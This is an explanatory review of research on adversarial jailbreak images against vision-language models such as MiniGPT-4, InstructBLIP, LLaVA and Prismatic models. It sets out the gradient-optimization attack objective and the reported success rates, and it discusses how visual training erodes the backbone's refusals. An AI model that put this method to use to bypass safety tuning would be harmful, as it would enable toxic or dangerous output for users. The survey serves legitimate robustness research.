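# How architecture and language backbone affect vision-language model susceptibility to adversarial jailbreak images

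## How an image reaches the language model and how a gradient attack uses that path

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Most open models join two existing networks, a vision encoder that turns an image into a set of feature vectors and a language backbone, the pretrained language model that writes the answer. A smaller network between them, the connector, passes the encoder's features to the backbone. Many backbones have also gone through safety tuning, which trains them to refuse harmful requests.

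In 2023 several research groups showed that a specially altered image, called a jailbreak image, can often make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. A program creates the image through gradient optimization. It computes how each pixel would have to change to make a harmful answer more likely, shifts the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. Some models are easier to jailbreak this way than others, which may be due to the connector, the backbone and its safety tuning, the vision encoder, the image resolution or the size of the model. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked some of the first open models and found that small design decisions seemed to matter a good deal, but they left the explanation to future work.

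### From pixels to visual tokens

LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is a convenient example. Its encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. This version takes a square image 336 pixels wide and divides it into patches 14 pixels wide. That gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and the encoder produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. The connector converts each vector to the width that the backbone uses for words, which is 5,120 numbers in the larger version of the model, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), a paper on a bilingual descendant. The backbone then receives the 576 converted vectors, called visual tokens, in the same sequence as the vectors for the user's text.

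LLaVA-1.5's connector is a projector, the simplest of the three common kinds. A projector handles each feature vector separately. In the first LLaVA, it was a single matrix W that multiplied the features Z to produce the visual tokens H (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*). LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a two-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP). Projectors produce more visual tokens for larger images, although some designs merge neighbouring vectors to limit the number. In Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, the MLP combines each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one. A 224-pixel image has 16 × 16 = 256 patches, which gives 64 merged vectors. The model then adds a marker at each end, for a total of 66 tokens (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2-VL*).

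A query transformer, or Q-Former, instead produces a fixed number of vectors whatever the size of the image. The one in *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) outputs 32, one for each of its learned query vectors. The queries draw information from the encoder's output through cross-attention, which gives each query a weighted mixture of information from the encoder's vectors. For a 224-pixel image the encoder supplies 257 vectors (256 patches and one summary vector), so the Q-Former must discard most of the detail. *BLIP-2* calls it an information bottleneck and trains it to keep what is most useful for producing text. The encoder and the backbone are both frozen, meaning that training does not change their weights, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats this arrangement as a template for later models. The Q-Former is also much larger than a projector, with 188 million parameters against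 about 21 million for the MLP in a seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6.

Unlike a projector, InstructBLIP's Q-Former takes in the user's instruction along with the image features, so the same picture yields different visual tokens for different requests (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023).

The third kind of connector, the cross-attention adapter, places no visual tokens in the language model's input. The standard example is Flamingo, a 2022 model from DeepMind, which adds new layers to the language model that let text tokens attend to the visual features. *Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes its connector as a cross-attention module, but the module uses 256 learned queries and passes its output to the backbone as input tokens, so it functions as a small query transformer.

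### The attack objective and the image gradient

Let x stand for the pixel values, q for the user's request and y for a text that the attacker wants the model to produce. The encoder computes features z = e(x), the connector turns them into visual tokens h = c(z), and the backbone computes o = b(h, q), the scores from which it chooses each successive word. (For InstructBLIP the connector also takes q as an input.) Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models*, write the model as the same nested function. The attacker searches for an altered image x′ that solves:

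minimize L(x′) = −log p(y | x′, q), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The loss L is low when the model assigns y a high probability. The perturbation budget ε limits how much any pixel value can change. With ε = 16/255, each red, green or blue value can change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, sum the loss over a small set of texts and leave the request out of the optimization, because they want one image that works with many requests. In some runs they also remove the budget, since someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't need to hide the change to the image.

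Qi and colleagues explain why an image can jailbreak a model that refuses the same request in text by pointing to prompt tuning, a method that adapts a frozen language model by optimizing the vectors at its input. Visual tokens are such vectors, and the BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP papers call them soft prompts. An attacker who optimizes the image is therefore tuning a prompt, restricted to the prompts that some image can produce. The restriction is mild. A 224×224-pixel image in MiniGPT-4, another early open model, takes up 32 tokens and has about 10^362,507 possible pixel settings, while 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow only 10^128 combinations. Unlike words, pixel values are also close to continuous, so gradients can guide the search.

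The gradient itself follows from the chain rule:

∇L = Eᵀ · Cᵀ · Bᵀ · g

Here E, C and B are the Jacobians of the encoder, the connector and the backbone. A Jacobian is a matrix of how much each output changes for a small change in each input. The last factor, g, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the backbone's scores. It is large when the model assigns y a low probability and shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1.

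For a small budget ε, the attacker's best change lowers the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values in ∇L. For a 336 × 336 image with three color channels, this sum has 338,688 terms, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect. The larger any of the three Jacobians is in the directions that matter to the attacker, the stronger the attack.

**Encoder.** E is large when small changes to the pixels change the features a lot. Ordinary training of an encoder such as CLIP does not penalize this sensitivity, but training on attacked images does. Every attack has to pass through the encoder first, so a less sensitive encoder should help with any connector and backbone, provided the later stages do not amplify the remaining change.

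When the connector is a projector, each visual token depends on only one feature vector, and in the first LLaVA the connector's Jacobian is the same matrix W for every patch of every image. A Q-Former lets each query draw on all the features, but its output has only 32 × 768 = 24,576 numbers, so a small change to the image can move the backbone's input in at most 24,576 independent directions. In LLaVA-1.5 the limit is the number of pixel values, 338,688. The Q-Former's narrower output may well discard some of what an attacker adds, but the number of directions doesn't measure how sensitive the model is along those that remain, and an attacker needs only one sensitive direction that leads to y. Only experiments can show whether the narrower connector is safer.

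With a cross-attention adapter, the visual features enter the backbone at several layers, so the gradient becomes a sum of products, one for each of those layers. Whether this makes an attack more or less effective depends on how strongly the added layers influence the model's output.

The backbone affects the attack through B, which determines how steeply the answer changes as the visual tokens change, and through the loss at which the attack starts. Safety tuning makes harmful text unlikely, so the attack starts from a higher loss and has to reduce it further. But safety tuning doesn't necessarily make B smaller. In principle, a model could therefore refuse very reliably when it sees ordinary images and still be jailbroken quickly by optimization.

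This analysis applies only near a single image. A real attack takes many steps, and the gradient changes along the way. A small gradient can stall the search even when a jailbreak image exists. Carlini and colleagues tested text attacks on cases where they knew a successful input existed, and the better of two leading methods still failed on nearly 90 percent of them. An attack on a vision-language model may likewise fail because the attack is weak.

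### What a given attack measures

The objective above defines a jailbreak attack. A degradation attack instead aims to make the model's answers wrong. For example, it might make a model miscount the people in a photograph, and any wrong count would be a success. A jailbreak has to steer the model towards a particular kind of answer that its training discouraged, so a model that is easy to confuse is not necessarily easy to jailbreak.

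The difference also shows in the gradient. In their degradation attacks, Zhang and colleagues maximize the mean squared difference between the output of either the encoder or the connector and its value for the clean image. Neither loss passes through the backbone, so B and g drop out of the optimization. Such experiments can reveal a good deal about encoders and connectors, but nothing about refusal or safety tuning.

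Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute every factor in the gradient. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimizes the image on one model and tries it on another, hoping that the two gradients point in similar directions. Zhang and colleagues study an intermediate case, in which the attacker has the encoder's weights and knows the type of connector, but doesn't have the connector's weights or know anything about the backbone. This case is realistic because many developers start from the same few public encoders. According to Zhang and colleagues, LLaVA, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all use either CLIP's ViT-L/14 or the ViT-g/14 from EVA-CLIP, a later encoder of the same family, and all keep it frozen during training. A transfer attack succeeds only when the two models share a weakness, so a target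 that resists one may still be highly vulnerable to a white-box attack.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered under attack. It means little without the share of harmful outputs that the same model gives with an ordinary image, because two models with the same attack success rate can differ greatly in how much the altered image contributed. Qi and colleagues report both rates. On requests about violence and crime, MiniGPT-4 produced harmful output 50.1 percent of the time with an ordinary image and 80.0 percent with an image altered within a budget of 16/255, so the attack accounts for about 30 points of the 80.

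A person, a classifier or a word list may judge whether an attack succeeded, and their criteria differ. Qi and colleagues inspected some outputs by hand and scored others with automatic toxicity classifiers. Carlini and colleagues searched for listed words, so they counted an output in which the model swore at the user and then said it was joking. Every attack in their image experiments succeeded, so they could not rank models by success rate and instead reported how large a change to the image each success had required. Success rate at a fixed distortion budget and distortion at a fixed success rate are both reasonable measures of susceptibility, but their values are not directly comparable.

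### The models compared

The table covers the models used most often in the early experiments, along with their later relatives. Vicuna, the most common backbone, is a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA and trained on conversations with ChatGPT, from which it learned a similar tendency to refuse harmful requests. The MiniGPT-4 entries come from *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), except for the input size, which comes from Qi and colleagues. The entries for LLaVA-1.6, also known as LLaVA-NeXT, come from the project's release announcement (LLaVA, 2024), except for the encoder and connector details, which come from a later post on design choices (LLaVA, 2024).

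| Model | Vision encoder | Connector | Language backbone | Input resolution | Frozen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | Q-Former from BLIP-2, then one linear layer | Vicuna | 224 px | Encoder, Q-Former and backbone; only the linear layer learns |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | Q-Former that also reads the instruction, then a linear layer | FlanT5-XL or XXL; Vicuna 7B or 13B | 224 px | Encoder and backbone |
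| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | One linear layer | Vicuna | 224 px | Encoder throughout; backbone in stage 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Two-layer MLP | Vicuna v1.5, 7B or 13B | 336 px | Encoder throughout; backbone in stage 1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Two-layer MLP | Vicuna v1.5 7B or 13B; Mistral 7B; Nous-Hermes-2-Yi 34B | 336 px tiles, up to 672 × 672 or 336 × 1344 | Encoder and backbone in stage 1; nothing in stage 2 |
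| Qwen-VL | OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | One cross-attention layer with 256 learned queries | Qwen-7B | 448 px (224 px in stage 1) | Backbone in stage 1; nothing in stage 2; encoder in stage 3 |
| Qwen2-VL | ViT initialized from DFN, 675M parameters | MLP that merges 2 × 2 vectors | Qwen2: 1.5B, 7.6B or 72B | Variable | Backbone in stage 1; nothing in stage 2; encoder in stage 3 |

The last column matters for attacks in two ways. First, if the backbone stayed frozen, as in MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, its safety tuning is intact, and without an image the model behaves exactly like the original Vicuna. In the LLaVA and Qwen families, visual instruction tuning (training on conversations about images) changed the backbone's weights and may have changed its tendency to refuse. Second, an attacker can download an exact copy of any encoder that stayed frozen. The LLaVA-1.6 announcement lists the full model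 as trainable in the second stage, so its encoder presumably differs from the public CLIP weights, though perhaps not enough to stop an attack from transferring.

Secondary descriptions of these models sometimes disagree with the developers' own. Carlini and colleagues state that part of MiniGPT-4's Q-Former was fine-tuned, whereas its developers, Zhu and colleagues, report training only the linear layer. The table uses the developers' descriptions. The same model name can also refer to versions with different backbones. The LLaVA that Qi and colleagues attacked used LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, which Meta had given far more safety tuning than Vicuna received.

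### Why a difference between two models has no single cause

Carlini and colleagues found that attacks on LLaVA succeeded with image changes about a third as large as those needed for MiniGPT-4. This comparison can't show whether MiniGPT-4's Q-Former caused the gap, because the models differ in several ways. Both take 224-pixel images and use Vicuna, but they have different encoders, and the backbone receives 256 visual tokens in LLaVA and 32 in MiniGPT-4. LLaVA's developers also retrained the backbone, while MiniGPT-4's did not, and the training data differ. Any of these differences could explain the gap, alone or in combination, and one might even partly offset the others.

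Nearly every comparison of released models is confounded because the models differ in several ways at once. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran a degradation attack on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, and Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy. They suggest that architecture and training may both have contributed, but a comparison of two finished models can't show much more than that. Comparing successive versions of one model has the same problem. The connector, resolution, Vicuna version and training data all changed between LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5.

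Researchers have also struggled to separate the effects of architecture and training data on ordinary capability. In the LLaVA-1.5 paper, Liu and colleagues note that LLaVA does better in conversation and InstructBLIP does better on short factual questions about images. They call the root cause "elusive" because the two models differ so much in architecture and data. They therefore started from one model and added changes step by step. When they replaced the linear connector with a two-layer MLP and kept everything else the same, a standard perception score rose from 1323.8 to 1355.2, so they could attribute the rise to the connector. Studies of susceptibility to jailbreak images need the same kind of controlled experiment.

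Some released models come closer to that standard than others. MiniGPT-4 and the Vicuna versions of InstructBLIP share an encoder, a connector design and a frozen backbone, and differ mainly in how the Q-Former was trained and whether it reads the instruction. InstructBLIP is available with four backbones, all using the same encoder. The seven-billion-parameter Vicuna and Mistral versions of LLaVA-1.6 were trained on the same images and conversations. Even in these families, changing the backbone changes more than one thing. The developers had to train a new connector or adapt an existing one for each language model, and Vicuna and Mistral differ in both their original training data and their safety tuning.

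## Attacks on released models: MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA

The earliest evidence on which models are easiest to jailbreak comes from white-box attacks on a few released models in 2023 and early 2024. All of them were vulnerable, but their ranking by susceptibility differs between studies, partly because the researchers measured it in different ways.

### Toxic output from three models

Qi and colleagues attacked 13-billion-parameter versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both combine a Q-Former with a frozen Vicuna. LLaVA uses a linear projector, and its backbone here was LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. Meta had trained that model to refuse harmful requests partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers that people prefer. Qi and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no open model of the time had more safety training.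 LLaVA training usually updates the backbone, but they kept LLaMA-2 frozen to preserve its safety training. Their model therefore differs from the LLaVA that other groups tested.

They optimized each image to make the model more likely to produce a small set of derogatory sentences. They then paired each image with 1,225 text prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of passages that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored each output on six attributes, such as profanity and threats. An output counted as toxic if any score exceeded 0.5. The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs, averaged over three runs.

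| Image | MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna) | InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | LLaVA (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| Altered, ε = 16/255 | 53.6 | 61.3 | 30.3 |
| Altered, ε = 32/255 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 52.3 |
| Altered, ε = 64/255 | 67.2 | 59.9 | 51.5 |
| Altered, no limit | 66.0 | 55.7 | 50.6 |

InstructBLIP's rate falls from 61.3 to 55.7 percent with a larger budget, even though a larger budget permits every image that a smaller one does and so cannot weaken the best possible attack. The standard deviations for that model are between 3 and 5 points, so much of the fall may be noise. It may also be that fitting the derogatory sentences more closely does not make other kinds of toxic text more likely. In either case, these rates measure only what one attack achieved, and each model could do worse under a stronger one.

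*Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) uses these figures as a baseline for an attack that does not use the model's gradients. On InstructBLIP, that attack reached 55.5, 56.0 and 57.1 percent at the three budgets. These rates are slightly below the white-box rates and vary almost as little with budget. InstructBLIP's vulnerability therefore seems to level off at the smallest budget tested, whereas MiniGPT-4's keeps rising up to 64/255.

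### End level, rise and odds

Qi and colleagues summarize their white-box attacks by the highest rate of toxic output achieved on each model. The attacks raised toxic output from 34.8 to 67.2 percent on MiniGPT-4, from 34.2 to 61.3 percent on InstructBLIP and from 9.2 to 52.3 percent on LLaVA. MiniGPT-4 is the most susceptible of the three and LLaVA the least if judged by the rate under attack, but LLaVA is the most susceptible if judged by the increase, which was 43.1 points, compared with 32.4 for MiniGPT-4 and 27.1 for InstructBLIP.

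Percentage points have a drawback when the starting rates differ this much. A rise from 9 to 19 percent counts the same as a rise from 50 to 60, although it more than doubles the amount of toxic output. Odds take the starting rate into account. If p is the share of toxic outputs, the odds are p / (1 − p), the number of toxic outputs for each non-toxic one. For LLaVA:

odds with an ordinary image = 0.092 / 0.908 = 0.101

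odds under attack = 0.523 / 0.477 = 1.096

odds ratio = 1.096 / 0.101 ≈ 10.8

The same calculation gives 3.8 for MiniGPT-4 and 3.0 for InstructBLIP. Another reasonable measure is the net share of previously non-toxic outputs that the attack turned toxic. Before the attack, 90.8 percent of LLaVA's outputs were non-toxic. The attack reduced that by 43.1 percentage points, or 47 percent of the non-toxic outputs. By this measure the three models are fairly close, and MiniGPT-4 is slightly worse than LLaVA.

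| Measure | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest toxic rate under attack | 67.2% | 61.3% | 52.3% |
| Rise over an ordinary image | 32.4 points | 27.1 points | 43.1 points |
| Odds ratio | 3.8 | 3.0 | 10.8 |
| Non-toxic outputs lost | 50% | 41% | 47% |

The right measure depends on the purpose. A company choosing a model to deploy would care most about the rate of toxic text under attack, because that is the rate an attacker would get. A researcher asking how much the altered image contributed has to correct for the rate with an ordinary image. The rise and the odds ratio both do this, but they make different assumptions about what counts as an equal effect at different starting rates. The odds ratio would be the natural choice if an attack added a fixed amount to the log-odds of toxic text whatever the model's starting rate, but these experiments don't test whether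 that happens.

The highest rates also come from different budgets: 64/255 for MiniGPT-4, 16/255 for InstructBLIP and 32/255 for LLaVA. At 16/255 for all three, the toxic rate rises most for InstructBLIP, by 27.1 points, compared with 21.1 for LLaVA and 18.8 for MiniGPT-4. LLaVA still has the largest odds ratio, at 4.3 against 3.0 for InstructBLIP and 2.2 for MiniGPT-4. At every budget in the table, LLaVA has both the lowest toxic rate under attack and the largest odds ratio.

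The results also depend on the classifier. Qi and colleagues scored the outputs again with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. With an ordinary image, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP were less than a point apart on Perspective API, but they scored 29.1 and 36.4 percent on Detoxify. At 32/255, LLaVA's score rose by 33.3 points on Detoxify, compared with 43.1 on Perspective API, but this was still well above MiniGPT-4's rise of 22.2 points.

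### The size of the change needed

Carlini and colleagues asked how little they had to change an image to make a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. They started from images of random noise and measured the change by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The attack succeeded every time on every model, with these mean distortions:

| Model | Mean ℓ2 distortion | Standard deviation |
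|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Instruct) | 2.51 | 1.45 |
| MiniGPT-4 (RLHF) | 2.71 | 2.12 |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 3.91 | 0.36 |

LLaMA-Adapter feeds visual information into the inner layers of the language model through learned prompts, so in that respect it resembles a model with cross-attention adapters. Carlini and colleagues describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the mean distortions in their table differ only by factors of about 3 to 4.5. The standard deviation for MiniGPT-4 is nearly as large as its mean, so some attacks on it probably needed little more distortion than a typical attack on LLaVA.

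All of these changes are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distortion of 0.86 spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel color image changes each value by about 0.6 on a 0-to-255 scale. Even the 3.91 for LLaMA-Adapter is only about 2.6 on that scale, far below the smallest budget that Qi and colleagues used. Carlini and colleagues say there is no inherent reason to minimize distortion and that they report it to show how easy the attacks are. The differences between models would matter if an attacker had to keep the change invisible, but they offer no protection against a user who wants to misuse a model and can supply any image.

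Carlini and colleagues do not define the "RLHF" version of MiniGPT-4. Its backbone was presumably StableVicuna, which their appendix links to and which Stability AI presented as the first open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. If so, the extra safety tuning made no clear difference, because the gap between 2.51 and 2.71 is much smaller than the spread.

LLaVA was the easiest model to attack in Carlini and colleagues' study but had the lowest toxic rate in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Both versions had a linear connector, but Carlini and colleagues attacked one with a retrained Vicuna, while Qi and colleagues attacked one with a frozen Llama 2. One would expect this reversal if the backbone mattered more than the connector, although the two groups also measured different things.

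### Compliance with harmful requests

Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, optimized an image to make a model begin answering each of 25 harmful requests, with no limit on the pixel changes, and then tested the image on 100 other requests. They attacked a version of MiniGPT-4 and its successor, MiniGPT-v2, both of which use Llama 2 as the backbone. Each model complied with 92 percent of the new requests. When the researchers optimized an image for one request at a time, the success rates were 77.5 percent for MiniGPT-4 and 77 percent for MiniGPT-v2. They suggest that an image optimized on many requests works better because the requests are closely related.

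The same two models looked much more resistant in a harder test, where the researchers searched for a single bounded change that would work when added to many different photographs. They ran the search separately for eight categories of harm. On new requests, the success rate averaged 11.5 percent for MiniGPT-4 and about 15 percent for MiniGPT-v2. The order varied by category, with rates of 38 percent for MiniGPT-4 and 12 percent for MiniGPT-v2 on requests about bombs, but 4 and 38 percent on requests about firearms. These reversals may mean little, since each category had only five test requests. The contrast with the 92 percent is more informative, because it shows that a low success rate can reflect the constraints on the attacker even when the model has almost no resistance to an attacker without them.

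The near-identical results for the two models are weak evidence about architecture, because Niu and colleagues do not describe the connectors and 92 percent leaves little room for a difference to appear. They also give no rate for ordinary images on the same requests, so neither the increase nor the odds ratio can be calculated.

### Whether a safety-tuned backbone helps

The results of Qi and colleagues suggest that safety tuning lowers a model's initial rate of toxic output but does not stop the attack. With an ordinary image, the Llama 2 model produced toxic text about a quarter as often as the Vicuna models. Under attack at 16/255, its rate was 30.3 percent, still below MiniGPT-4's 34.8 percent without an attack. At 32/255, the gap between the two had shrunk to 7.1 points, from 25.6 with an ordinary image. This pattern is consistent with safety tuning raising the loss at which an attack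 starts without making the backbone less sensitive to the image.

One clear failure is enough to show that safety tuning does not stop the attack, and Niu and colleagues' 92 percent on Llama 2 models is a second, on requests that the models are supposed to refuse. It is plausible but less certain that safety tuning lowers the starting rate. An ordinary photograph probably has little influence on how toxic a continuation is, so the encoder and connector are unlikely to explain most of the gap. But the models also format the user's text differently. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA place it in a chat format with a system message, and LLaVA's message tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. InstructBLIP just joins the image and the text. A model that treats the benchmark passage as a message to answer may well produce less toxic text than one that continues it, whatever its safety tuning.

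The backbone's contribution to the remaining gap under attack is even harder to determine, because the Llama 2 model also differs from the other two in its encoder and connector.

Text attacks give some further evidence of what safety tuning protects against. When Carlini and colleagues placed optimized text after the user's question, the stronger of their two methods succeeded 61 percent of the time on LLaMA, which had no explicit safety tuning, and 8 percent of the time on Vicuna. Their image attacks succeeded every time on models built on Vicuna. Qi and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack more closely within MiniGPT-4 by replacing its 32 visual tokens with 32 optimized word tokens. The best text raised the toxic rate to 54.8 percent, against 66.0 percent for an image with no limit on its perturbation, and the text search took about 12 times as much computation. Since the backbone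 was the same, the same weakness must have been easier to exploit through the image, at least with the methods available then. Qi and colleagues caution that better text optimization could narrow the gap.

### Toxic text and useful harmful help

The three-model comparison tested how models continue provocative text, and a model can produce an insulting continuation without overcoming any refusal. It did not measure the most serious kind of jailbreak, in which the model gives someone practical help with something dangerous. For harmful requests, Qi and colleagues give figures only for MiniGPT-4. They wrote 40 requests, sampled ten answers to each and inspected them by hand. Under the strongest attack in each category, the share of harmful answers rose from 26.2 to 78.5 percent on requests to attack identity groups and from 48.9 to 91.1 percent on requests for disinformation. These results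 show that an image optimized on derogatory sentences can also weaken refusals of other kinds of request. Qi and colleagues report similar results on InstructBLIP and LLaVA but give no figures, so the three models cannot be ranked on this test.

Even for MiniGPT-4, the size of the effect depends heavily on the test. On 1,000 adversarial prompts from a dataset published by Anthropic, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 9.4 percent of answers with an ordinary image and 24.7 percent with an image altered within 32/255. A reward model, which scores how good an answer is, gave low scores to 36.3 percent of answers before the attack and 56.5 percent after it. A ranking of models could therefore change with the judge, especially if the models answer in different styles. The difference between judges is extreme in a transfer test on Qwen-VL-Chat. *Red Teaming GPT-4V* (2024) reports a success rate of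 42.6 percent when it counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but 2.9 percent when the judge is Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content.

Many of the answers counted as successes in the early studies also gave poor help. Carlini and colleagues, who judged outputs by a word search, describe one answer about getting away with murder as "rather poor advice" and attribute this to the model's limited competence. Niu and colleagues counted any relevant answer as a success, even one that only repeated or rephrased the request. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *OmniSafeBench-MM* that attacks are difficult to evaluate fully by success rate alone, and instead score answers for harmfulness, detail and how well they match the request.

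A more capable language model may refuse more often but give more dangerous answers when an attack succeeds. A toxicity score reflects only the difference in refusals, so it could make a capable, well-tuned backbone look safer than it is.

### Which combinations failed

The studies cover at least three of the four combinations of the two main connectors and the two backbones. Attacks succeeded on Vicuna with a Q-Former (MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP), Vicuna with a linear projector (the LLaVA that Carlini and colleagues tested) and Llama 2 with a linear projector (the LLaVA that Qi and colleagues tested). Niu and colleagues' version of MiniGPT-4 may combine Llama 2 with a Q-Former, but a model's connector can change between versions along with its backbone. Neither connector is a reliable defense, despite the Q-Former's narrow output. Both groups that tried their images on other models found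 that some worked there too.

These results cannot separate the connector's effect from the backbone's, because no study covers all the combinations with the same attack and judge. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, both models with a Q-Former use Vicuna, and the only model with a linear projector uses Llama 2.

MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP are the best-matched pair, since they share most of their design. Their toxic rates with an ordinary image were almost equal. Under attack, InstructBLIP's rate was 7.7 points higher at 16/255, and MiniGPT-4's was 7.3 points higher at 64/255. Besides their Q-Formers, they differ in the Vicuna release (v0 in MiniGPT-4, v1.1 in InstructBLIP) and the prompt format. InstructBLIP got no consistent advantage from its Q-Former, which also reads the user's text and so might have weakened an image optimized without a request. Because the order of two such similar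 models reversed when the budget changed, a gap of a few points between less similar models is weak evidence about their architecture.

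## Experiments that change the language backbone or its safety training

Researchers can test the backbone's role more clearly than by comparing released models if they build several models that differ only in the language backbone and attack them all in the same way. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) came close to this by using the Prismatic family of models.

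### The Prismatic models

Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues built the family in *Prismatic VLMs* (2024) to find out which design choices make a vision-language model more capable. They first reproduced LLaVA-1.5, then changed one thing at a time, such as the encoder, the backbone or the length of training. They held everything else constant, including the random starting values and the order of the training examples.

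Karamcheti and colleagues found that skipping LLaVA-1.5's first training stage, in which only the projector learns, reduced training compute by 20 to 25 percent and slightly improved average performance. Their later models therefore use a single stage, which keeps the encoder frozen but updates the backbone's weights from the start. This means that safety results for a Prismatic model built on Llama 2 Chat are for a modified version of the network Meta released.

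Schaeffer and colleagues used the same code to build 18 more models, combining three choices of encoder with six newer backbones: Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3 Instruct, Mistral Instruct, Phi 3 Instruct and two sizes of Gemma Instruct. The original family already included Vicuna and the base version of Llama 2, which has no safety tuning. Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat are probably the most informative pair, because Meta made the chat model from the base model. But the chat model received general instruction training as well as safety tuning, so safety tuning is not the only difference between them.

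### Thirty models attacked one at a time

Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 of these models, with backbones including Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3 Instruct, Mistral Instruct and Gemma Instruct. For each model, they optimized one image to make harmful answers to a large set of requests more likely, then tested it on requests they had held back. The language model Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and useful each answer was on a five-point scale, which they converted to a score from 0 to 1. An image that makes a model produce nonsense therefore doesn't count as a successful jailbreak. They also tried two automatic safety classifiers, but the results often differed from the researchers' own judgment.

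The attack succeeded on all 30 models in fewer than 500 optimization steps each. It took a similar number of steps whether or not the backbone had gone through instruction or safety training. Images optimized against one model had almost no effect on other models.

Earlier attacks on Llama 2 models had shown that a safety-tuned backbone does not by itself protect a model from a white-box attack. The Prismatic experiments extend this result to models from several developers, using one training recipe and one attack. But they do not show that all backbones are equally susceptible, because the attack may have been too powerful to reveal a difference, and training on images may have weakened the backbones' refusals before the attack began.

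### Why an unlimited attack can hide differences

Schaeffer and colleagues describe no limit on how much an attack could change the image, and their objective doesn't include one. They started some attacks from random noise. They note that each value in a 512 × 512 color image can take any of 256 levels, which allows roughly 10^1,900,000 different images, and suggest this freedom may explain why each model was jailbroken so quickly.

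The smallest perturbation budget at which an attack succeeds might be 1/255 for one model and 64/255 for another. An attack with no limit on perturbation size succeeds on both, so its success rate doesn't reflect this difference. This ceiling effect is a realistic concern here because Carlini and colleagues found three- to fourfold differences in distortion.

Schaeffer and colleagues also optimized single images against groups of eight models at once. Each image jailbroke all eight, and optimizing it took about as many steps and reached about the same final loss as an attack on one model. This suggests that the attack is strong enough that a moderate difference in resistance between two backbones would hardly slow it.

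The number of steps an attack needs is a finer measure than whether it succeeds, and a safety-tuned backbone might need more steps because its loss starts higher. However, "fewer than 500" is only an upper limit, so step counts could still differ considerably between backbones, and they do not measure distortion. Even without an attack, scores varied by about 10 percentage points on many models because of randomness in the answers, so a small effect of the backbone would be hard to detect.

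Repeating the attack on Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat with several small perturbation budgets would largely settle whether safety tuning affects resistance. If the chat model resisted at 1/255 or 2/255 while the base model failed, safety tuning would have a measurable effect that the unlimited attack did not reveal.

### How training on images weakens refusals

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, vision-language models are vulnerable partly because building them can unintentionally remove the language backbone's safety training. None of the open models in their overview had received new safety training after developers added vision.

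Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) tested for this loss in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* by comparing three vision-language models with language models from the same families: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat. Each model received 40 harmful questions, alone and with each of four written jailbreak prompts. The vision-language models also received either a relevant photograph or a plain white image. The researchers labeled all 1,800 answers by hand.

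All three vision-language models gave harmful answers more often than their language-only counterparts. The difference was largest for LLaVA, at 6 percentage points without a jailbreak prompt and 27.5 points with one. With a jailbreak prompt, the white image led to more harmful answers than the relevant photograph, so the picture's content can't be the main cause of the difference.

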